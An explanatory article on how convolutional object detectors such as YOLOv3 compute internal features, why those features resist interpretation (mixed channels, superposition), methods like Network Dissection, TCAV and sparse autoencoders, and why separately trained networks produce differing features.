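# Why the Features Inside Convolutional Detectors Are Hard to Read, and How Far They Agree Across Separately Trained Networks

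## What a convolutional detector computes between the image and the boxes

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a class ("car", "person") and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the object. A convolutional detector does this with a convolutional neural network, a long chain of layers that apply small grids of weights across their whole input. To train the network, people draw and label boxes on many thousands of images, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's boxes come close to the drawn ones.

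A convolutional detector computes millions of intermediate numbers, called features, between the image and the boxes. An engineer can print all of them, but they have no labels, and a second detector trained separately on the same images produces different numbers. Both facts make it hard to know what a detector has learned, and they have led to research on measuring how far the features of two networks agree.

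### One street image, layer by layer

YOLOv3 is a good example because its layout is simple and researchers have studied its features. In *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023) trained it on dashboard photographs of streets, scaled to 416×416 pixels. A photograph with a car near the middle reaches the network as 3×416×416 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel.

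The first layer has 32 filters. Each has a 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 27 weights in all. In an operation called convolution, the layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. For simplicity, take a grey image and a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1 over a patch with brightness 0.2 in the left column and 0.9 in the right. It is 0 over a uniform patch of road, and −2.1 over the reverse edge, from bright to dark. The grid of sums from one filter is called a channel, and it maps where in the image the pattern the filter responds to occurs.

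A nonlinear step follows, because a stack of convolutions with nothing between them would amount to a single linear operation. The standard choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes YOLOv3's backbone as using batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance, and then leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a small fraction of their size. Plain ReLU has a gradient of zero wherever its input is negative, so the training algorithm gets no signal there, whereas leaky ReLU has a small but nonzero gradient.

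At five points in the chain, the filters move two pixels at a time instead of one, which halves the map's height and width. This is called downsampling. The number of channels doubles at the same points. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lists the layers for a 256×256 image. For the 416×416 street photograph, the sizes are as follows.

| Stage of the YOLOv3 backbone | Channels | Map size | Numbers in all |
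|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 | 416×416 | 5,537,792 |
| After 1st downsampling | 64 | 208×208 | 2,768,896 |
| After 2nd | 128 | 104×104 | 1,384,448 |
| After 3rd | 256 | 52×52 | 692,224 |
| After 4th | 512 | 26×26 | 346,112 |
| After 5th | 1,024 | 13×13 | 173,056 |

Within each stage, layers with 3×3 filters alternate with layers with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter combines only the channels at a single position. Shortcut connections add the input of each small block of layers to its output, so part of the signal passes through unchanged.

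Everything up to this point is the backbone, which extracts features. *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) divides a detector into a backbone, a neck that collects feature maps from different stages, and a head that predicts classes and boxes. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) still describes current YOLO networks in these terms. Ljungqvist and colleagues, however, count the neck as part of the head, so "the head" includes the neck when they report that it differs between two detectors.

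The neck exists because each cell of the 13×13 map covers 32×32 pixels of the input, and a distant pedestrian may be smaller than that. YOLOv3 therefore enlarges a late map to 26×26, stacks it with the 26×26 map from the backbone, runs a few more convolutions, and does the same at 52×52. This combines the detail in the finer backbone maps with information that only the deep layers have computed.

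The head then predicts three boxes in every cell of all three grids. Each box has four coordinates, one "objectness" score and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 numbers per cell. The coordinates are corrections to a preset box shape, or anchor. Suppose the car's centre falls in column 6 of the 13×13 grid, counting from 0, and the anchor is 116 pixels wide. The horizontal centre is 6 + σ(t), where t is the network's raw output and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If t = 0, the centre lies at 6.5 cells, or 208 pixels from the left edge. The width is 116 × eˢ, where s is a second output, so s = 0.2 gives about 142 pixels. The three grids together produce 10,647 candidate boxes for this photograph, most of which are not useful. A final routine, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring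 box where several overlap on the same object and discards the others.

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector that predicts classes and boxes in a single pass over a dense grid. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced another. It applies small filters to several feature maps of different sizes to score and adjust a fixed set of default boxes. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. In the best-known example, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), both stages use the same convolutional features.

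Some new detectors are only partly convolutional. The review *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026) describes a YOLO27 family whose two small models remain convolutional, while the two larger ones predict boxes with a transformer decoder, which uses attention to gather information from across the image. Even the largest model keeps convolutions in its shallow and middle stages.

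### From feature maps to a table of images

A convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers, or tensor, with C channels, H rows and W columns. For the street photograph, the last layer before the fifth downsampling in YOLOv3 gives C×H×W = 512×26×26. The feature vector at any of the 676 positions, such as the one over the car's front wheel, is the list of the 512 channel values there. It depends on an area of the image, the receptive field, that is much larger than the 16×16 pixels beneath the position, because every 3×3 convolution on the way brings in neighbours. Bochkovskiy and colleagues put the receptive field of YOLOv4's backbone at 725×725 pixels, which is larger than their entire 512×512 input. The vector at the wheel may therefore also reflect the road, the kerb and the car behind.

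To compare networks, researchers usually want one vector per image. There are two common ways to get it.

Pooling replaces each channel with one number, typically its average over all positions, so a 512×26×26 feature map becomes a vector of 512 numbers. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, pool this way when they look for human concepts in detectors. They argue that the result is more stable, takes less compute and does not depend on where in the image the concept appears. But pooling greatly weakens the signal from small objects. If a channel has the value 10 at the one position where a distant stop sign stands and 0 at the other 675, its average is about 0.015.

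Flattening keeps every value and writes the whole block as one list of 512 × 26 × 26 = 346,112 numbers. One problem is that position now matters. If the car moves one cell to the right, its values land in different places on the list. The other problem is size, since the flattened first layer of YOLOv3 would hold 1.1 billion numbers for the 200 images that Ljungqvist and colleagues used. To avoid this, they shrank the images to 32×32 pixels for the comparison, which reduces the 512×26×26 block to 512×2×2 and the deepest maps to a single position. The detectors had been trained on images thirteen times as wide, and Ljungqvist and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation.

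Either way, the vectors for n images stack into the representation matrix X, which has one row per image and one column for each of the p features. Some papers use the transpose, with one column per image. For 200 images at the 512-channel layer, X is 200×512 after pooling and 200×346,112 after flattening.

Nearly every comparison method begins by centring X, which means subtracting each column's mean so that each entry shows how far an image is from the average on that feature. The variance of a feature is the mean of its squared centred values. A feature with zero variance has the same value for every image, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

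Features also vary together, and principal components describe how. Take four images, A to D, and only two features, with values A (8, 7), B (2, 1), C (6, 3) and D (4, 5). The means are 5 and 4, so the centred values are A (3, 3), B (−3, −3), C (1, −1) and D (−1, 1). Each feature has variance 5. When plotted, the four points form a long diamond tilted at 45 degrees, with variance 9 along its long axis and 1 across it. The long axis is the first principal component, the direction in which the images differ most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as features. In matrix terms, the principal components are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n for centred X, and the eigenvalues are the variances, here 9 and 1. Real layers have far more features, but after centring, n images can vary in at most n − 1 directions,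 so a table of 200 images has at most 199 components with any variance, even with 346,112 columns.

### Three ways to change the numbers

The same diamond shows how two networks can have "the same" features with different numbers. Each change below multiplies X on the right by a p×p matrix, and anyone who knows the matrix can reverse the change exactly.

A permutation puts the features in a different order. With two features it swaps the axes, so an image at (8, 7) moves to (7, 8). The columns of the table keep the same values, and only their numbering changes. Two networks differ by a permutation when they have the same features in a different order, so that channel 12 in one might do what channel 300 does in the other.

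A rotation turns the cloud of points about the centre. Turning the diamond clockwise by 45 degrees puts A and B on the horizontal axis at 4.24 and −4.24, and C and D on the vertical axis at −1.41 and 1.41. The first feature now has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, and neither column matches a column of the old table. The distances between images stay the same. In this field, "rotation" usually includes reflections too (the mathematical term is orthogonal transformation), so every permutation is also a rotation.

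A general invertible linear map can also stretch and shear. Tripling the vertical axis of the turned diamond moves C and D out to −4.24 and 4.24, which makes the diamond a square. No information is lost, since dividing by three reverses the change, but the geometry is different. Before the stretch, C's nearest neighbour was D, 2.83 away, and A was 4.47 away. Now A is closer, at 6, and D is 8.49 away. The shape also no longer has a long axis, because the variance is 9 in every direction.

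Researchers disagree about whether two tables that differ only by such a stretch should count as the same representation, and the main comparison methods differ on this point.

The two tables often come from two training runs, each of which trains a network from one random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it fixes the starting weights and the order in which the images arrive. Two detector runs can share some starting weights even when their seeds differ. Ljungqvist and colleagues trained every model twice, with seeds 0 and 1, but every model began with a backbone already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The seed set the starting weights of layers 75 to 106 only. If the backbones of two such runs agree, part of the agreement may come from the weights they both started with.

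### Why anyone wants to read or compare these features

The most practical reason comes from automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026. Under these rules, manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk. They do this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a report of the forum's March session on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

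*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through such an argument for a YOLO network that detects British traffic signs, following an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins translates these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The developers then train many distinct candidate networks, keep those that pass, and choose the one with the best balance between false alarms and misses. Further checks add haze to the images until the chosen network fails.

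All of that concerns the detector's output. The specification also requires confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality and properties", and test scores are weaker evidence for this. A candidate that finds stop signs partly by the pole beneath them would pass on any test set in which the signs stand on poles, and the developers would have no reason to suspect the problem until they looked at the features. Two candidates with equal scores might differ in whether they rely on the pole. Mikriukov and colleagues likewise criticize comparing networks by performance alone, because it leaves out how the networks store what they have learned.

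Suppose an engineer spends months working out what the channels of one detector respond to and puts the findings into the safety case. Six months later, the manufacturer retrains the network on new data. The new version may score just as well, but its channels hold different numbers, so someone has to decide whether the old findings still apply.

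## Why a feature vector cannot be read one number at a time

Training adjusts a detector's weights to give correct classes and well-placed boxes. It scores only the output, so it does not favour channels that are easy to understand. A network that spreads "wheel" over two hundred channels can score as well as one with a channel that responds only to wheels, as long as its later layers can still find the car.

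Rotating the channels of a feature map leaves the detector's output unchanged if the next layer's weights are rotated to match. Suppose that at one position a "wheel" channel has the value 3 and a "window" channel has the value 1, and that a filter in the next layer weights them by 1 and 2. Its sum is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees changes the values to 2.83 and −1.41, each a mixture of wheel and window. If the filter's weights are rotated in the same way, to 2.12 and 0.71, the sum is still 6 − 1 = 5, and the detector outputs the same boxes. The same holds for any rotation Q of any number of channels, because multiplying the rotated feature vector Qf by the weights WQᵀ gives the same result as multiplying the original vector f by the original weights W.

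This freedom is limited because ReLU acts on each channel separately. It would turn the −1.41 into 0, so a layer can't always produce the rotated channels itself. This gives the channel axes a role that other directions lack, which might push training towards channels that each mean something. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites work on both sides, as well as an argument that the answer depends on the architecture.

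Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that each channel responds to only one part of an object. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a channel in a late layer may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. To tie each channel to one part, they added a term to the training score that rewards a channel for having a single peak of activity, at one place on the object, and only on objects of one category. They accepted that this might reduce accuracy slightly.

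### Testing channels against labelled concepts

The best-known test of single channels (also called units, neurons or filters) is Network Dissection. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used a set of images called Broden, labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

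For each channel, they find the value it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. They enlarge the channel's map to image size and mark the pixels above that value. Then they compare the marked area with each concept's labelled area using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The channel is labelled with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that IoU is above 0.04.

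That threshold is lenient, because when the marked and labelled areas are the same size, an overlap of about 8% is enough to pass. Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of networks. The best channels for buses and airplanes in two deeper networks scored far above the threshold, at more than 0.25.

In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters confirmed a short written description for 194 of the 256 channels. Of these, 114 responded to objects and 16 to object parts. Raters also judged whether a phrase fitted most of a channel's top-activating image patches. They voted yes 91% of the time for the human descriptions and 71% of the time for the automatic labels.

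To test whether any direction in feature space would look as meaningful as a single channel, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels and repeated the test. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, and in partial rotations, larger rotations caused larger drops. They then froze the lower layers of a similar network and retrained the upper ones, once on the original features and once on rotated features. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So training had produced many readable channels even though the network did not need them to reach about the same accuracy.

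This contradicts an earlier result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no distinction between single channels in late layers and random combinations of them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and suggested that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They examined the images that most activate each direction, and these seem to belong together even for a random combination. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect when one of their rotated directions seemed to match heads consistently in its top image patches but scored lower over the whole dataset. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence because it covers all the images.

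*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many readable channels in state-of-the-art networks, including networks trained without labels. In the first layer, people can often read a filter directly from its weights, as with the edge filter with −1 down one side and +1 down the other. Researchers have also described channels a few layers deeper that respond to curved edges at particular angles.

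Two findings count against relying on channel labels in a detector such as YOLOv3. First, a channel can respond to more than its label names. In GoogLeNet, another classifier, Zhou and colleagues found one channel that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Second, batch normalization, which YOLOv3 uses throughout its backbone, can reduce the number of concepts with a matching channel. Adding it to AlexNet reduced that number significantly, while raising accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the axes rotate more easily during training. It does not rule out readable channels, since ResNet, which also uses it, had the most matched concepts of the architectures they compared.

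### How many channels one concept takes

Network Dissection picks the best channel for each concept, but even that channel may detect the concept poorly. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much better a combination of channels does. They kept the Broden images and the 0.5% threshold, so each channel is either on or off at each position. They then trained one weight per channel for each concept. The method marks a position as "dog", for example, if the weights of the channels that are on there add up to a high enough total. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the single-channel test, so the two are directly comparable.

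In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of concepts when the task was to mark the concept's pixels, and for 88% when the task was to tell whether the concept appeared in the image. Most of the exceptions had few example images or covered less than 1% of the picture, which makes the weights hard to train.

Fong and Vedaldi also repeated the test with only the channels that had the largest weights. For marking pixels, performance peaked at 8 channels for object parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognizing a concept anywhere in the image, most categories levelled off by about 50 channels, and scenes by about 15. These category averages show where extra channels stop helping a linear combination, not how many channels the network itself uses.

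A single channel can also serve several concepts. One channel in the same layer was good at finding the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. That group at least has a sensible description, "torso of a farm animal", although the dataset has no such label. In the first layer, about 15% of the channels were the best available match for 20 or more different concepts in the pixel task. The count is this high partly because the first layer has few channels. With about 11 concepts for every channel, some sharing is unavoidable.

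### More features than channels

Every layer is short of channels. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while Broden has pixel labels for 682 of the concepts that Fong and Vedaldi used, and a street scene contains many things that nobody has labelled. A network can get round this shortage by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

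Two channels, which may have negative values, can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart, for example wheel at (1, 0), head at (−0.5, 0.87) and sign at (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, their vectors add. To recover one concept, a later layer multiplies the two channel values by the two entries of that concept's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

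| In the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Recovered wheel | Recovered head | Recovered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel and head | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one concept present at a time, the later layer gets every answer right, but someone who looks only at channel 1 cannot tell a head from a sign, because both give −0.5. The last two rows show that two concepts together come out at half strength and all three cancel completely. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), which illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions, gives the general condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than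 features. Larger layers have much more room than this example suggests, because a space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. In its experiments, very small networks had to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparse, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

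Channels can mix features even without superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a simpler possibility, in which a network has no more features than channels but spreads each feature over several channels, as in the rotated wheel and window. The right rotation would then separate all the features perfectly, whereas no rotation can do this in superposition because there are more features than channels.

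It is hard to tell which of these causes applies to a given detector, because nobody has a complete list of its features. If a shortage of channels were the main cause, wider layers should be easier to read, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 channels, many more concepts gained a matching channel. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few more.

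### What people can predict from pictures of a channel

In practice, people interpret a channel by looking at images that activate it strongly. They can take these images from a dataset or synthesize them with a method called feature visualization. The method starts from an image such as random noise, computes how each pixel affects the channel's value, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the value, and repeats. Penalties on high-frequency noise make the result look more like a picture.

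*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether such images help people predict a channel's behaviour. Each participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine image classifiers and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

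When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. But the two new photographs were the most and least activating in ImageNet, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. Many people can therefore recognize what activates a channel most but not predict how it will respond to a more typical image. Most of the images a detector receives on the road are typical.

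Larger networks were no easier to read. The nine models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and from about 60% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet, but their scores with photographs hardly differed. The two newest designs did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. This is some evidence against the idea that more channels would mean less superposition, but the models differed in many other ways. The study also tested one channel at a time, so a feature that was clear along some other direction would get a low score.

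Fong and Vedaldi found the same weakness in strongly activating images using a different method. In many images that contain a dog or a train, the best single channel for that concept never passes its threshold, so it marks nothing. They recommend showing examples from the whole range of scores. When they did this for dogs and airplanes, the trained combination of channels marked sensible areas in most of the low-scoring images, while the single channel did so only near the top of the range.

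Some synthetic images are also hard to interpret, even when the method works as intended. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows a late-layer neuron's image, which blends a yellow dog with a bathtub. Synthetic images can be made to mislead, too. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to add a "fooling circuit" to a network so that its feature visualizations show any chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet stays the same. This requires access to the network and doesn't mean that ordinary visualizations are false, but an outside assessor could not rely on pictures supplied by a manufacturer with a reason to make a detector look sound.

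### Turning features back into images

Another approach is to look for an image that could have produced the whole feature vector, instead of studying single channels. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) did this in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, mainly for HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a hand-designed summary of edge directions that many detectors used before convolutional networks replaced it. They built a dictionary of small image patterns and a matching dictionary of the HOG features for those patterns. To invert a feature vector, they found a few entries in the feature dictionary whose weighted sum gave that vector, then added up the corresponding image patterns with the same weights.

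People who saw these reconstructions named the object correctly 38% of the time, out of 20 categories. With the standard diagram of HOG features they scored 19%, and computer vision PhD students scored 23%. The reconstructions also explained some strange errors. For example, a detector had reported a car in a patch of sea water, and the image rebuilt from the features looked like a car. The features didn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart, so a better classifier using the same features was unlikely to help.

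The method also works on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, where the reconstructions are blurry but keep rough shapes and colours. Vondrick and colleagues could produce several different images with nearly the same feature vector. This limits the technique, because a reconstruction is only one of these possible images and its details may come from the dictionary.

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, started from the other end of the network. They chose a set of classes and boxes and searched for an image that would make a modern detector output exactly those. The usual method of following gradients back to the pixels fails here, because non-maximum suppression simply discards boxes and passes no gradient back. So they alternate between two steps:

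1. Find the smallest change to the detector's raw candidate boxes that would give the wanted result. The candidate nearest to each wanted object gets that object's class and position as its target, and any other candidate that would survive gets "background".
2. Change the pixels slightly so that the raw output moves towards these targets.

After 1,000 rounds, the images contained recognizable wheels, faces and shoes. Cao and Johnson got object parts and textures without a clear overall structure when they required only the right class from the detector, and blobs with roughly the right outline when they required only the right box. The class and box predictions therefore seem to depend on different information, even though they share most of the network.

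They also asked for a single object and left the rest of the image unconstrained. When they asked for a carrot, broccoli appeared beside it. In 1,000 repetitions for each category, people appeared next to more than 20% of beds, but beds rarely appeared next to people. The developers of the traffic-sign detector would want similar evidence about the pole under the stop sign. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because an object can appear in the synthetic image without being necessary for the detection. Cao and Johnson say only that detectors seem likely to use such context.

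To test texture more directly, they repainted objects in real photographs with a different texture and left the background alone. The detectors' confidence in the class fell, most of all for large objects, while the boxes stayed about as accurate. But neither the synthetic images nor the repainted ones show which channels carry the texture or the context.

### Looking for a concept's direction

If a concept is a direction across many channels, one can try to find that direction. Kim and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2018 under the name TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, describe how it works. For the concept "wheel" and the class "car", the steps are:

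1. Collect images that show wheels, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the feature vector z of each image at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It learns weights v and an offset b so that v·z + b is positive for wheel images and negative for the others. Scaled to length 1, v is the concept vector.
4. For each image of a car, compute how a small change in each feature would alter the score for "car", and take the product of this gradient with v. If it is positive, a small step in the wheel direction raises the score.
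5. Report the share of car images with a positive product, and repeat with new random images to rule out chance.

With two features, a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (2, −1), the product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "wheel" would slightly favour "car". *FastCAV* replaces the classifier in step 3 with a simple average, so its concept vector points from the mean of all the images to the mean of the wheel images. This makes the calculation 46 times faster on average, which matters because one flattened layer can have 100,000 features or more.

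Step 3 is the weak point because the classifier may separate the images by something other than wheels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, with 148 concepts. For "horse", they trained an ordinary concept vector on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horse-free images that this vector wrongly classed as horses, and trained a second vector to separate them from other horse-free images. On average over the 148 concepts, vectors trained this way, without any images of the concept, still recognized it 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary vectors and 50% for guessing.

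The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of what an ordinary concept vector detects may therefore be the concept's surroundings. Performance on the training images doesn't reveal this, because a layer with far more features than there are images almost always allows a perfect separation, as it did for all 148 concepts here. Checking where in the image the vector responds is a better test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that methods that account for position produced vectors closer to the intended concept.

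TCAV can find only the concepts that someone thinks to look for. ICE, a method from 2021, looks for directions without labels. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A user picks a class, collects images of it, and chooses how many concepts to look for. ICE stacks the feature vectors from every position of every image into one large table, then factors it into two smaller ones, with no negative numbers in any of the tables. One of the smaller tables lists the concept directions, and the other gives the amount of each concept at each position.

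Suppose a layer has three channels and ICE finds the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A position with channel values (4, 3, 3) is then exactly 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. If the classifier weights the three channels by 1, 0 and 2, the score from this position is 4 + 6 = 10. The first concept contributes 2 × 2 = 4 of that, and the second contributes 6. Because the directions and amounts cannot be negative, concepts can only add to one another, and in practice this tends to separate the parts of an object. Across positions, the amounts of each concept form a map, and the user names the concept after looking at the images where it is strongest.

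Real tables don't factor exactly, so the contributions add up to the score of the reconstructed features, which may differ from the true score. Kůr and colleagues prove that this gap can't exceed the average reconstruction error multiplied by a constant for how sharply the later layers respond to change. The simple sum also relies on a classifier that averages each channel over the image and then applies a single linear layer, whereas a detector has a neck and a head at that point. YOLOv3's leaky ReLU also lets small negative values through, which the factorization cannot accept as they are.

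### Sparse autoencoders

ICE usually extracts a handful of concepts from one class, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition for a whole layer. It is a small network that turns a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original vector by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. In the example with two channels, a perfect sparse autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), where only the number for "head" is nonzero.

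Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models and then spread to vision models, mostly transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them to produce features that people can test by changing them and watching the output. There is less work on convolutional networks. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) cites one application of sparse autoencoders to them, from 2024, but builds sparsity into a convolutional network from the start so the features don't need untangling afterwards.

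In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how readable sparse autoencoder features are. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three vision transformers and three image collections. A language model guessed each feature's concept from captions of image patches that activate it, then used that guess to predict the feature's activity on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

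The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the original vectors, but their average readability scores ran from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures, such as feature sparsity and the overlap between feature directions, didn't predict the readability score either. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, since a caption leaves out much of what is in a patch. In a study with human participants, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the study used only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

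## Why two networks give different numbers for the same image

Suppose an engineer trains the same detector twice, with different random seeds, and passes one street photograph through both networks. The two feature vectors over a car's wheel will look unrelated. Part of the difference is only in how each network orders and scales its channels, which doesn't affect the predicted boxes. Another part comes from randomness in training that changes what the channels respond to. The difference can be larger if the detectors also have different layers or training images.

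### Differences that leave the output unchanged

In a simple example, two networks, A and B, each have two channels in the same layer. At one position in the same image, A gives the features (3, 0) and B gives (0, 6). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. But a filter in A's next layer weights the channels by 2 and 5, while the corresponding filter in B weights them by 5 and 1. A's sum is 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6, and B's is 0 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 6, so both filters pass the same number to the rest of their networks.

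Network B is the same as network A, except that the channels have swapped places and the active one has twice the value and half the outgoing weight.

Swapping works for any number of channels, because ReLU applies the same function to each channel separately. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the reordering as a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector. If a layer has weights W₁ and biases b₁, and the next layer has weights W₂, replacing these with PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. A layer with 512 channels has about 10^1166 possible orders. Shortcut connections rule out some of these, because they add each channel of one layer to the same-numbered channel of a later layer, which requires both layers to use the same order.

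A channel can be rescaled without changing the network's output because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c, and the same holds for leaky ReLU. For example, doubling a channel's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. A negative c would fail because ReLU would then pass the values it previously set to zero.

Training does not favor any particular order of channels, so the random seed determines the order in each network. If two networks differed only in the order and scale of their channels, an engineer could reorder and rescale the channels of the second network and apply every finding from the first to it.

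### Differences that come from the training run

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change makes two training runs diverge. They made two copies of ResNet-20, a small convolutional classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions.

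Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two trained copies had found nearly the same solution by mixing their weights in varying proportions. They measured how far the loss, the error that training reduces, rose above that of the originals. The largest rise, called the loss barrier, would be close to zero if the solutions were nearly the same. It was large, and reordering the channels of one copy to fit the other did not reduce it. The researchers conclude that the copies probably differ in what they compute, but can't rule out that a better search would find an order that removes the barrier.

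The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them just 0.5% of the way through training. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were orders of magnitude more stable. Two detectors that start from the same pre-trained backbone, like those of Ljungqvist and colleagues, should therefore differ less than two trained from scratch. However, Kwok and colleagues tested classifiers and language models, not detectors.

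Runs can also differ in ways that don't affect the detector's output. Suppose every filter in the next layer gives two channels equal weights, so that only their sum matters. One network may give (4, 2) and another (5, 1), and both sums are 6. The difference between the two channels can vary from image to image without affecting the boxes. Training therefore doesn't constrain this difference, which depends largely on the random starting weights. Sorting and rescaling the channels can't remove this kind of disagreement.

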